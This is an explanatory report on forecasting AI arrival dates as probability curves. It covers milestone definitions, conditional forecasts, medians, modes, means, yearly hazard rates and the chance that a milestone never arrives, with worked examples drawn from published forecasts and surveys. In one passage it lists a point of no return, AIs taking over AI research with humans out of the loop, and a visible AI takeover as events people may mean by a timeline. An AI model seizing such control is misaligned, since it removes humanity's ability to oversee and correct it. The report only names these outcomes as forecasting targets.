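# Forecasting AI timelines with a probability distribution over arrival years: how to report and update it

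## What is being forecast, and why one year is not enough

An AI timelines forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Many of the best-known forecasts are single dates. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lists several, including Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010 and Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of 2029, which he has kept since. A single date doesn't show how confident the forecaster is, or how much earlier or later the event might happen. Other forecasters therefore publish a curve that gives a probability for each of many years.

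The year in which the milestone arrives is an unknown quantity, T. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. The forecast gives, for each year t, a credence that the milestone arrives in or before that year. This credence is written P(T ≤ t), and as a function of t it is the cumulative distribution, F(t). These credences describe what the forecaster knows and believes, because the milestone will arrive once or never and there are no repeated trials in which to count how often it came by 2030.

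A real example comes from Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a group that builds models of AI progress. The milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), AI that a leading AI company would keep in preference to all its human software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each gave a curve for AC in August 2026, and Halstead's passes through these points:

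| Date | Credence that AC has arrived |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | 10% |
| January 2029 | 50% |
| January 2030 | 60% |
| January 2035 | 80% |
| January 2050 | 90% |

The table obeys the two rules that any such curve must obey. It never falls, because an AI that has arrived by 2030 has also arrived by 2035. A forecaster who gives 40% by 2030 and 35% by 2035 has made a mistake, whatever the facts about AI turn out to be. And it never exceeds 1. It need not reach 1 either: the missing 10% in Halstead's last row covers arrival after January 2050 and no arrival at all. Subtracting one row from another gives the credence for the stretch between them, so Halstead put 20% on AC arriving between January 2030 and January 2035. (The whole group moved to earlier dates that November.)

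### What a single year hides

Suppose two forecasters at the start of 2027 both give a 50% chance of arrival by January 2036, so that is their median date. One thinks the remaining work is long but fairly predictable, and gives 5% by January 2030 and 90% by January 2042. The other thinks today's methods are either nearly enough or missing something basic that may take decades to find, and gives 35% by January 2030 but only 65% by January 2060. The second forecaster's probability of arrival by January 2030 is seven times the first's. A ministry deciding whether to have an emergency plan ready by 2030 needs that probability and cannot work it out from the median alone.

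Published forecasts also differ in this way, though less starkly. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) each put their own inputs into the same model to forecast when a "superhuman coder", a milestone somewhat more demanding than AC, would arrive. Both medians were 2027, but Lifland's 80% range, which runs from the date with 10% credence to the date with 90%, was 2025 to 2039, while Jurkovic's was 2025 to 2033. In the August 2026 curves, Daniel Kokotajlo and Halstead both gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, but their medians were fourteen months apart (November 2027 and January 2029) and their 90% dates were almost twenty years apart (April 2030 and January 2050).

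### Which milestone

These numbers are meaningless until the forecaster says which event T is the date of. The usual term, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), is too loose to define that event. The AI Futures Project uses it only as a vague name for a group of ideas, and forecasts a series of narrower milestones instead.

AC comes first in that series. To define it precisely enough for a simulation, the group imagines a present-day AI company with no human programmers, where the AI can use 5% of the company's computing power. The AI is an AC if the work goes as fast as it would with human programmers and no AI.

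The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Beyond coding, it has "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from their results. In the group's model, a SAR must also meet the test for an AC, so SAR cannot arrive before AC. A forecaster's probability of SAR by any date therefore cannot be higher than their probability of AC by that date.

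Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of mental work, including AI research. The test again imagines the system in the present day and asks whether, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the jobs that people in the United States do remotely. It need not do all of them at once. The group warns that its extrapolation from skill at AI research to skill at everything else is very rough.

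Human-level machine intelligence, which surveys usually call high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), is harder to place because some definitions demand more than others. One version is AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is easier to reach than TED-AI. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, it meant unaided machines that outperform humans at every possible task, which is at least as hard to reach as TED-AI. The median answer was 2047 for that version and 2116 for a neighbouring milestone, the point at which all human occupations could be fully automated. Newspapers would call both milestones AGI, yet the medians are 69 years apart, though some of that gap may come from how the survey put its questions.

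Transformative AI (TAI) is a different kind of milestone because it is defined by its effects. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a forecast of TAI for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, needed something measurable. In the AXRP podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra gave the working definition that economic growth becomes ten times faster. An economy that now doubles about every 25 years would double in about two and a half.

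The rough expected order is therefore AC, SAR, TED-AI and then TAI, with HLMI just before or just after TED-AI, depending on the version. TAI's place is the least certain. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that some kinds of AI could transform society without human-level cognitive abilities, in which case TAI could come before TED-AI. TAI could also come long after, because a capability can exist inside one company before it changes the economy. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three dates that forecasts tend to conflate: when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when society measurably changes. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity. Wide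 use can come much faster, as when ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz ran into the same problem in November 2026, when many people were revising their timelines at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, listed six events that people may have in mind when they say how much time is left:

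1. the development of an AI system with particular capabilities;
2. some impact in the physical world;
3. a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how things play out;
4. AI taking over AI research and development, with humans in practice out of the loop;
5. a visible takeover, with AIs clearly in charge;
6. the death of every human being.

Someone who says "three years" and means the third event may hold the same view of the future as someone who says "eight years" and means the second. Even one person's record can mix different events. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) plots Kokotajlo's median for AGI over several years as one line. The statements behind that line include a November 2020 forecast of an even chance of the point of no return by 2030, and a November 2023 median of 2027 for the automation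 of 99% of fully remote jobs. The line shows the general drift of his forecasts, but it doesn't reliably show how far his forecast for any one event has moved.

Forecasters disagree about how closely these milestones will follow one another. Mowshowitz expects a SAR to lead quickly to TED-AI, because the company that has one can use it to build better AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that people with long timelines usually reject that step, because they think progress outside AI research will have to wait for things such as data from other fields, which automated AI researchers cannot simply produce. On that view, news that AI is speeding up work inside an AI company is evidence about SAR but almost none about TED-AI. A forecast can be reported well without settling this disagreement, but the disagreement is a good reason to publish a separate curve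 for each milestone, so that new evidence can move one without moving the others.

Better definitions will not make everyone agree. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. For example, the three August 2026 forecasts shared a milestone and the same basic model, but their medians for AC ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

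### On what condition

A forecaster also chooses whether to make the forecast unconditional or conditional, and readers often miss this choice. An unconditional forecast gives the probability that the milestone will arrive by a certain date, weighting each possible future by how likely it is. A conditional forecast gives that probability assuming something else is true, most often that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

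Conditional and unconditional forecasts can differ widely. Suppose a forecaster gives TED-AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if there is no deliberate slowdown and a 20% chance if there is one, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 25%. The unconditional figure is three quarters of 60% plus one quarter of 20%, or 50%. If the forecaster later raises the chance of a slowdown to 75%, the unconditional figure drops to 30%, even though their view of the technology has not changed.

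Lifland and Jurkovic stated their conditions in full in April 2025: no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown by governments or AI companies, and no serious disruption of supply chains. Later forecasts from the same circle were vaguer. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not been clear about whether it was forecasting what would actually happen. Its supplementary notes implied an allowance for slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. The group decided that its future forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) words this as "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", which differs slightly from the April 2025 conditions. If a war cut off the supply of chips, the April 2025 forecast would no longer apply. On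 a plain reading, the resulting delay would count against the November 2026 forecast, because the war would not be a deliberate slowdown of AI.

The group chose a conditional forecast because it considers one more informative than guessing how likely each degree of slowdown is. That seems right for people deciding whether to slow AI down. They want to know what happens if they do nothing, and a forecast that already includes their own likely response would make that harder to see. Sarma and colleagues go further and ask for several conditional forecasts side by side, one for each policy or level of investment, because an official can learn little from a bare 20% chance of an event about whether any action would change it. But a student choosing a career, or a pension fund, needs the unconditional forecast, because any slowdown that happens will affect them too. And if a slowdown does come,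 nobody will ever learn whether the conditional forecast was right.

Sources are also hard to compare. Forecasting websites settle questions by what actually happens, so their forecasts should already include any delay that participants expect from governments and companies. It would be a mistake to read the difference between such a forecast and an AI Futures Project curve as a disagreement about technology.

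### Who publishes these forecasts, and for whom

The oldest forecasts came from individual researchers, and some of the most influential had a practical purpose. In 2016, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. That is only one point on a probability distribution, but it mattered to a funder that was then making the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Cotra's report, which Open Philanthropy published in draft in 2020, gave a whole distribution, with a median of 2050.

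Surveys collect probability estimates from hundreds or thousands of AI researchers, most of whom have probably not thought about the question for long. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus take answers from anyone and combine them continuously. The Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, who add that the platform's criteria are easier to meet than many common definitions. Modelling groups such as the AI Futures Project and the research institute Epoch AI calculate dates from stated assumptions about computing power and the automation of research.

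Sarma and colleagues write mainly for governments. They advise officials to use forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios, as a guide to what deserves preparation. They also advise them to decide in advance which observations would force a rethink, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. Different departments will want different milestones. Security rules have to follow the date when a dangerous capability first exists, while labour and education policy can wait for signs in the economy.

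Mowshowitz applies the same thinking to plans for advanced AI. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

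## Reading the curve: median, mode, mean and yearly risk

People usually quote only one number from a timelines forecast. Two correct numbers from the same curve can be decades apart, so it matters which one they quote.

Ajeya Cotra's August 2022 forecast is a good worked example because it has only four main points and Cotra discussed them with readers. The milestone is transformative AI (TAI). By August 2022, Cotra had come to think that AI able to do most of the work of AI research would be enough to bring about TAI.

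| Year t | F(t), credence that TAI has arrived by then |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 15% |
| 2036 | 35% |
| 2040 | 50% |
| 2050 | 60% |

Cotra warned that the numbers were volatile, and they are no longer a current forecast. To keep the arithmetic simple, "by 2030" here means by the end of 2030, which matches F(t) = P(T ≤ t).

### Percentiles and the median

For any credence q, the matching percentile is the earliest year in which the curve reaches q:

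t(q) = the smallest t for which F(t) ≥ q

The median is t(0.5), so Cotra's median is 2040. The 15th percentile is 2030 and the 60th is 2050. The four points stop at 60%, so they don't give the 90th percentile. Cotra added only that if most of the arguments for early arrival were wrong, the probability would climb very slowly to 75%. The 90th percentile might be 2100, or it might not exist, because a forecaster who gives TAI more than a 10% chance of never arriving has none.

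The median has the advantage that it doesn't depend on how the probability after it is spread out. Cotra could have put all the probability after 2040 in the 2040s or in the 2200s, and the median would still have been 2040. For the same reason, the median doesn't indicate how far from 2040 the arrival is likely to be.

For that, a reader needs the probability of each year, which is the step in the curve from one year to the next:

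P(T = t) = F(t) − F(t − 1)

Cotra's estimates give only the average yearly rise in credence between their dates. The credence rises by 20 percentage points over the six years from 2031 to 2036, or 3.3 points a year. It rises by 15 points over the next four years, or 3.75 a year, and by 10 points over the ten years after that, or 1 a year.

"50% by 2040" is a very different claim from "expected in 2040". If a railway company expects to open a line in 2040, an opening in 2030 or 2055 would be very surprising. Cotra gave 2040 only about a 4% chance of being the arrival year. She put 15% on arrival by 2030 and 40% on arrival after 2050 or never, so her forecast implied a 55% chance that TAI would not arrive between 2030 and 2050, the twenty years around her median.

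### Yearly risk

All these probabilities are as seen from August 2022. Someone who reaches the start of 2031 without TAI will want to know the chance of its arriving in the next six years, given that it hasn't come yet. The 15% for earlier arrival has dropped out, and the remaining 85% becomes the new whole:

P(T ≤ 2036 | T > 2030) = (0.35 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) = 0.20 / 0.85 ≈ 24%

The same calculation gives 0.15 / 0.65, or 23%, for 2037 to 2040 and 0.10 / 0.50, or 20%, for 2041 to 2050. The three figures are close, but they cover six, four and ten years, so a reader has to convert each to a yearly rate to compare them.

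That rate is the yearly risk, the probability of arrival in a given year provided it has not happened earlier:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t) = P(T = t) / (1 − F(t − 1))

Medical statisticians use the same quantity for patients' survival and call it the hazard. *Survival prediction models* points out that when time comes in separate intervals, the hazard is an ordinary conditional probability and so lies between 0 and 1. The chance of getting past year t without the event, S(t) = 1 − F(t), is the product of the chances of getting through each year up to t. In the notation of *Optimal designs for discrete-time survival models with competing risks*, with the details about individual patients left out:

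S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

P(T = t) = h(t) × S(t − 1)

These formulas let a forecaster build the curve from the yearly risks. *Analyzing Response Times and Other Types of Time-to-Event Data*, a methods article for psychologists, notes that the hazards (here, the yearly risks) completely describe the distribution, and invites readers to make up examples by picking numbers between 0 and 1. Almost any such list of risks gives a valid curve, whereas probabilities assigned directly to the separate years must not add up to more than 1.

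Cotra's average yearly risk for 2031 to 2036 is the constant risk h that would reduce the chance of no arrival from 85% to 65% in six years. Solving (1 − h)⁶ = 0.65 / 0.85 gives h ≈ 4.4%. Dividing the six-year risk of 23.5% by six gives 3.9%, which is too low because each year's risk applies only to the cases in which TAI has not yet arrived. The same calculation works for the other two stretches.

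| Years | Probability per year | Chance of arrival, if none before | Average yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031–2036 | 3.3 points | 24% | 4.4% |
| 2037–2040 | 3.75 points | 23% | 6.3% |
| 2041–2050 | 1 point | 20% | 2.2% |

From the first row to the second, the probability per year hardly changes, but the yearly risk rises by almost half. The risk averages about 2% from 2023 to 2030, triples by the late 2030s, and then drops by about two thirds, so the forecast as a whole describes a danger period.

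A reader objected to the drop, saying that after an uneventful 2040 they would give the following decade much more than a 20% chance. Cotra defended the general shape, arguing that in 2022 spending on large training runs was growing fast from a low base. If that growth hadn't produced TAI by the 2040s, companies would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would find it hard to keep increasing spending so quickly, so the chance of success in any one year would fall. The reader accepted this but replied that nobody can know the slowdown will come right around 2040, and that averaging over its possible dates would make the drop gentler. That seems right, because the four points imply that the yearly risk falls from 6.3% to 2.2% at a particular date, and Cotra's argument gives no reason for that specific date.

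The yearly risk can also fall without any slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to two possibilities. Either today's methods are nearly enough and the risk is 10% every year, or they are missing something and the risk is 1% every year. The forecaster's overall risk for the first year is 5.5%. After ten years without arrival, the first possibility looks less likely, so the overall risk falls to 3.5%, even though the risk under each possibility hasn't changed. Cotra's remark about the slow climb to 75% suggests that the 2022 numbers also reflect some of this reasoning.

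Forecasters still expect a rise and fall of this kind, but they now place it earlier. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) argues that by 2030 the AI industry will be taking such a large share of the world's chip production that it can no longer grow by drawing chips away from phones and games. He therefore expects progress to slow after that if AGI hasn't arrived. Brendan Halstead's August 2026 curve for the Automated Coder (AC), from the update by Lifland and colleagues, has its highest risk at the beginning. The yearly risk is about 25% in 2027 and 2028, 20% in 2029, 13% from 2030 to 2034 and under 5% from 2035 to 2049. If there is no AC by January 2030, the curve gives even odds of one by January 2035. If there is still none by then, it gives even odds of one within the next fifteen years.

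Cotra's later forecasts also imply a higher risk than the 2022 curve did. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 10% chance of near-full automation of AI research by the end of that year. This is a yearly risk, because the forecast covers a single year and was made knowing that the milestone hadn't yet been reached. It is about five times the average yearly risk that the 2022 curve gave for a similar milestone in the years to 2030. Some of Cotra's other predictions from that January soon looked too cautious. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by early March AI could already complete software tasks clearly longer than Cotra had predicted.

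Working out the yearly risk also helps catch mistakes. Besides the four main points, Cotra mentioned a 10% chance of TAI by about 2026. Several readers noticed that this left only 5% for the next four years and then 20% for the following six. The yearly risk would go from 2.6% down to 1.4% and then up to 4.4%. One reader suggested that growth in computing power might hit a limit before 2026, which could explain the dip but not the later rise. Another proposed moving the 10% point to 2027 or 2028. With 2028, the yearly risk rises steadily from 1.7% to 2.8% to 4.4%, which fits the story about growing spending much better. The problem is hard to spot in the cumulative percentages, which rise throughout in both versions.

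### The most likely year

The mode is the most probable arrival year, the t for which P(T = t) is largest. Cotra's four points do not determine it, because they fix the total probability in each interval but not how that probability is divided among the years within it. The mode therefore depends on how you interpolate between the points.

The table below compares three ways of doing it. The first uses straight lines, which give every year in a stretch the same probability. The second keeps the yearly risk constant within each stretch. The third is a smooth hump drawn by hand, in which the probability per year climbs until 2036 and then tapers off, from 3.2% in 2040 to 0.5% in 2050. This shape fits Cotra's comment that the probability from 2030 to 2036 should be smaller at first and larger later.

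| | Straight lines | Constant yearly risk | Smooth hump |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2033 | 25.0% | 25.7% | 23.1% |
| By 2038 | 42.5% | 43.0% | 43.2% |
| By 2045 | 55.0% | 55.3% | 57.2% |
| Most likely year | 2037 to 2040, tied | 2037 | 2036 |
| Its probability | 3.75% | 4.1% | 4.4% |

The credences for the years in between differ by only two or three percentage points, which is less than anyone can reliably judge. They are this close partly because all three curves are fairly smooth. The four points alone would allow any credence from 15% to 35% for 2033. A forecaster who expected a huge computing project to finish in 2045 could put 6% on that year and spread the remaining 4% over the rest of the decade. The curve would still pass through all four points, and its mode would be 2045.

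Even when the mode is well defined, arrival in that year can be unlikely. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examines Daniel Kokotajlo's curve for TED-AI (AI on a level with top human experts). The curve peaks in 2028, but its median is 2030, and Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that TED-AI would arrive by the peak. The chance for 2028 alone was at most about 18%, because the curve's 10% point fell in 2027 and the total by January 2029 was 28%.

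Ord also adds up the same curve by American presidential term. The current term, which ends in January 2029, gets 28%, the next gets 35%, and the one after that gets 13%, leaving 24% for later. So the most likely year is in the current term, but the most likely term is the next one, partly because the current term had only about three years left when Kokotajlo made the forecast. The mode always depends on how wide the intervals are, though, while the median hardly does.

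The mode is still useful for choosing a scenario to describe. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the detailed scenario *AI 2027* when 2027 was their most likely year for AGI. Their medians were somewhat later, and many newspapers missed the difference.

### The mean

The mean, or expected value, weights each year by its probability:

E[T] = sum over all t of t × P(T = t)

The mean, or expected value, is the summary that works worst for AI timelines. The blog post *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* points out that the mean is infinite or undefined if there is any chance that the milestone never arrives. The post describes an initial assumption that people quoting a timeline meant the mean, but concludes that most probably mean the median, which surveys and forecasting sites usually report.

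Even if TAI is certain to arrive eventually, the mean depends heavily on the part of the curve that forecasters know least about. If we join Cotra's points with straight lines and spread the first 15% evenly from 2023 to 2030, we still have to choose an average date for the 40% after 2050. The mean is 2049 if that date is 2070, 2061 if it is 2100, and 2101 if it is 2200. The median is 2040 in all three cases, and the rest of Cotra's forecast up to 2050 is also the same.

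The conditional mean, E[T | the milestone arrives at some point], avoids this problem by leaving out the futures in which the milestone never arrives. It can always be calculated if the late arrivals have a finite average date, but it can move in a misleading direction. Suppose the late arrivals average 2070 and the forecaster, now more doubtful about AI, moves 10 percentage points of probability from "after 2050" to "never". The milestone is now less likely to arrive, yet the conditional mean moves earlier, from 2049 to 2047, because late dates have less weight in the average.

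### Why the mode usually comes before the median, and the median before the mean

The simplest case is a constant yearly risk. If the risk is 5% every year, the first year has a 5% chance of being the arrival year. The second has a 4.75% chance, because the milestone can only arrive then if it didn't arrive in the first. Each later year has a slightly lower chance than the one before, so the mode is the first year. The curve passes 50% in year 14, which is the median. The mean is 1 / 0.05, or 20 years, and by then the chance that the milestone has arrived is 64%.

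So the same belief gives a most likely date of next year and an expected date two decades away, even though next year has a 95% chance of passing without the event. A reader of the post on two-year timelines commented that they usually think in terms of the mode, which makes their timelines sound shorter. Two people who both hold the 5% belief could argue about whether AI is coming soon if one quoted the mode and the other the mean.

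A distribution like this is right-skewed, meaning that most of the probability sits near the early end and a long, thin tail extends to the right. Timelines forecasts usually have this shape because arrival cannot come earlier than today but can come very late. The AI Futures Project, in a reply to a reader, adds that growth in computing power and the research workforce will slow over time. Progress that takes one year now would therefore take several years later, which spreads the probability of reaching the milestone over those years. Ord's own forecast for TAI, in the Forethought essay, has a median of 2038 and an 80% range from three to a hundred years away. The early end is about nine years before the median, and the late end is almost ninety years after it.

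The order of the three is only a rule of thumb, and von Hippel (2005) found that statistics textbooks state it too confidently. It can fail when a distribution has more than one peak, or when one tail is long but the other is heavy, and it fails most often for quantities that come in whole steps. A forecast about AI could have two peaks. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that today's methods succeed within five years, spread evenly over 2027 to 2031. Otherwise they think a new approach will take a generation, so they spread the other 70% evenly over 2050 to 2056. Their median is 2051, but their mean is 2046, a year to which they give no chance. For such a forecast, it is better to state the two possibilities and their probabilities than to look for one representative date.

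### What a shift in the median leaves out

Reports of a revised forecast usually give the change in the median, but the same change in the median can come with quite different changes in near-term probability. Between 2020 and 2022, Cotra's median moved from 2050 to 2040, and the credence for arrival by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. If Cotra had shifted the whole 2020 curve ten years earlier, the credence would have been about 40% by 2036, and about 25% by 2030 instead of the actual 15%. (Both estimates assume a straight line between the 2020 points.) If Cotra had instead moved just enough probability from after 2040 into 2037 to 2040 to bring the median to 2040, the credence by 2036 would have stayed at 15%.

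Shifting a curve d years earlier raises the credence in arrival by year t by F(t + d) − F(t), the probability that the old curve put on the d years after t. The effect is large where the curve is steep. Shifting Halstead's curve one year earlier would add about 20 points to the credence for January 2028, while the same shift to Cotra's 2022 curve would add fewer than 4 points to any of its four main figures.

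In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland expects AC later than Kokotajlo does, so similar shifts in their medians don't imply that the probabilities they give to AC arriving by, for example, the end of 2027 rose equally.

The near-term probability can also change while the median stays the same. A forecaster who raises Cotra's 15% by 2030 to 25%, but leaves the median at 2040, has made early arrival much more likely. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research deals with this by considering separately what the year's evidence means for timelines of under three years.

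## The tails: early arrival, late arrival and never

The left tail of the distribution is the probability of very early arrival, such as within three years. The right tail is the probability of very late arrival or none. Forecasters have the least evidence about the two tails, and each raises different concerns.

### What fills each tail

Arrival much earlier than current trends suggest would need a cause such as an unexpected breakthrough or a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. It could also happen because a supposed obstacle turned out not to matter. Wiblin says that more data and computing power were enough to produce highly useful AI agents about a year earlier than he might have guessed, although he saw no progress on the abilities that sceptics had said were missing, such as continual learning.

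Forecasters often make the early tail too thin. In August 2026, even the most aggressive curve from the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by 1.7 times or more that November. By November, Lifland and colleagues had concluded that AI had reached that threshold. Events with a 4% chance do happen, but the group decided that its model had been wrong and began looking for the fault. Wiblin also quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in March 2026 that the world was "around the 90th percentile" of his 2021 timelines. Christiano was evidently counting from slow to fast, since he added that arrival within one to four years fitted existing trends. This report's curves count from early to late, so his figure corresponds to about the 10th percentile here.

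The right tail has more sources. Wiblin lists four open questions that keep long timelines possible:

- how many different skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without help;
- whether today's training methods can produce abilities such as original insight, or learning from few examples;
- how far training on coding, where a computer can check the answers, improves messier work;
- whether research would speed up much after automation, or would still have to wait for computing power to run experiments.

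Wiblin expects computing power to grow more slowly from about 2030, which would lengthen any delay from these causes. Mowshowitz notes that companies or governments may yet act together to limit the pace of progress, which would also make timelines longer. An unconditional forecast should include that possibility in its right tail, unlike a forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown.

The forecaster's model may also be wrong. The AI Futures Project used to forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder (AC) by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues listed as a weakness of this method that nobody knows what task length corresponds to AC, or whether any finite length does. If none does, the trend could continue forever without reaching AC. They also noted strong disagreement about whether the trend will bend upwards, which would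 bring AC sooner. Doubt about a model should therefore widen both tails, but the right tail can widen more. The AI Futures Project told a reader that, for this reason, it might become less certain of the date if a year's evidence pointed to later arrival.

### Never mass

Part of the right tail may never turn into an arrival. Let q be the never mass, the probability that the milestone does not arrive at all, and let G(t) be the probability of arrival by year t if it does arrive eventually. Then

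F(t) = (1 − q) × G(t)

Let q be the probability that the AI milestone is never reached, and let G(t) be the probability that it is reached by year t, given that it is reached at all. The overall probability of arrival by year t is then F(t) = (1 − q)G(t). G approaches 1 as t increases, so F levels off at 1 − q. If q is above zero, the mean arrival year is infinite. A percentile exists only if its probability level is below 1 − q, so the median exists only if q is below one half.

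For example, suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that the milestone never arrives, and a median of 2040 if it does arrive. The unconditional chance of arrival by 2040 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so the unconditional median is later than 2040. It is the year by which the conditional probability of arrival reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

How much later that is depends on how steeply G rises after 2040. The table below uses one possible shape, in which the chance that the milestone is still to come, if it eventually arrives, halves every fourteen years from the start of 2027.

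| Never mass q | Chance by 2040 | Level G must reach for the median | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 2040 | 2073 |
| 5% | 47.5% | 52.6% | 2042 | 2086 |
| 10% | 45% | 55.6% | 2043 | none |
| 20% | 40% | 62.5% | 2046 | none |
| 40% | 30% | 83.3% | 2063 | none |
| 49% | 25.5% | 98.0% | 2106 | none |
| 50% | 25% | 100% | none | none |

Raising the probability of "never" from 0% to 20% moves the median by only six years, but raising it from 40% to 49% moves the median by 43. The 10th percentile barely changes, from 2029 in the first four rows to 2031 in the last.

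The probability that AI never arrives rises as years pass without arrival. For example, a forecast might give a 0.60 probability that AI has not arrived by the end of 2040, including 0.20 that it never will. If 2040 ends without arrival and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the probability of never becomes 0.20 / 0.60, or one third.

A forecaster can easily rule out "never" by accident. If the yearly chance of arrival always stays above some fixed level above zero, however low, the chance of getting through every future year without arrival is zero. At 0.1% a year, the chance of no arrival is still 37% after a thousand years, but it keeps falling towards zero. Some of the standard curves that people fit to forecasters' answers also make eventual arrival certain.

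A forecaster should say what "never" includes. The milestone might be impossible, humanity might ban it permanently, or civilisation might collapse first. A forecast that assumes no catastrophe and no slowdown leaves out the last two, so it should give "never" a lower probability.

### The right tail in a survey

Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They invited about 550 people and 170 replied. Some had attended conferences on the philosophy of AI or artificial general intelligence, some belonged to a Greek association of AI researchers, and some were among the hundred most cited authors in the field. The milestone was the less demanding version of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers only most human professions.

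Respondents were to assume that science would continue without major disruption. For a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, each person picked a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked a box marked "never".

| Chance of HLMI | Median answer | Mean answer | "Never" | Mean if "never" counts as 5000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 2 people (1.2%) | 2071 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 7 people (4.1%) | 2201 |
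| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 28 people (16.5%) | 2647 |

(The last column is worked out from the published means, on the assumption that all 170 people answered all three parts.)

These medians and means are taken across people, so 2040 is the median of many personal medians. The skew has the same effect as it does within a single forecast. Müller and Bostrom explain that nobody could give a date much earlier than the rest, but people could give one much later. If one respondent had changed their answer for a 50% chance from 2040 to 5000, the mean would have risen by about 18 years and the median would barely have moved.

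The "never" box makes the means harder to interpret. Müller and Bostrom left those answers out, so 2183 is the average for the 142 people who named a year and excludes the 28 most doubtful. Treating "never" as an infinite date would make all three means infinite. Treating it as the year 5000 gives the last column, which depends mostly on the choice of 5000. The median is easier to use because it only requires ranking "never" after every date. If the published medians also exclude these answers, restoring them would move the 90% median to the answer 60% of the way through the dated answers, ordered from earliest to latest. This is the same correction as the 62.5% above.

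The "never" ticks do contain some information about never mass. Someone who ticks "never" for a 90% chance may still think that HLMI will probably arrive, because the answer only implies more than about a 10% chance that it won't. Taken literally, the ticks mean that 28 people had a never mass above about 10%, seven above about 50%, and two above about 90%. But about 18% of respondents also ticked a statement that no method would ever contribute to HLMI, so some people's answers were probably inconsistent.

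The wording also matters. Müller and Bostrom reproduce a poll from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, which asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 41% chose "never" and another 41% chose "more than 50 years". Because fewer than half chose "never", the poll has a median answer, but that answer is the open-ended "more than 50 years".

### A case for late arrival

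Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, made one of the most detailed arguments for a heavy right tail in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). Erdil gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, and about a 30% chance that it would happen within ten.

Erdil estimates that people doing work that could be done from home earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and he expects AI to bring in that much revenue once it does all of that work. If the chip company NVIDIA's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. Erdil expects growth to slow before then, as it did for internet companies, whose revenue doubled about every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since, after inflation. In his middle forecast, the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

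If the growth rate falls by a fraction d with each doubling, each doubling takes 1 / (1 − d) times as long as the one before. Suppose revenue has to double seven more times and the first doubling takes a year.

| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Years for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 30% | 26 |
| 40% | 52 |
| 50% | 127 |

A forecaster who estimates growth at 30%, but could be wrong by 20 points either way, has a central estimate of 26 years until arrival and a range of 10 to 127 years. Symmetric uncertainty about growth therefore produces a range of dates that is heavily skewed towards late arrival.

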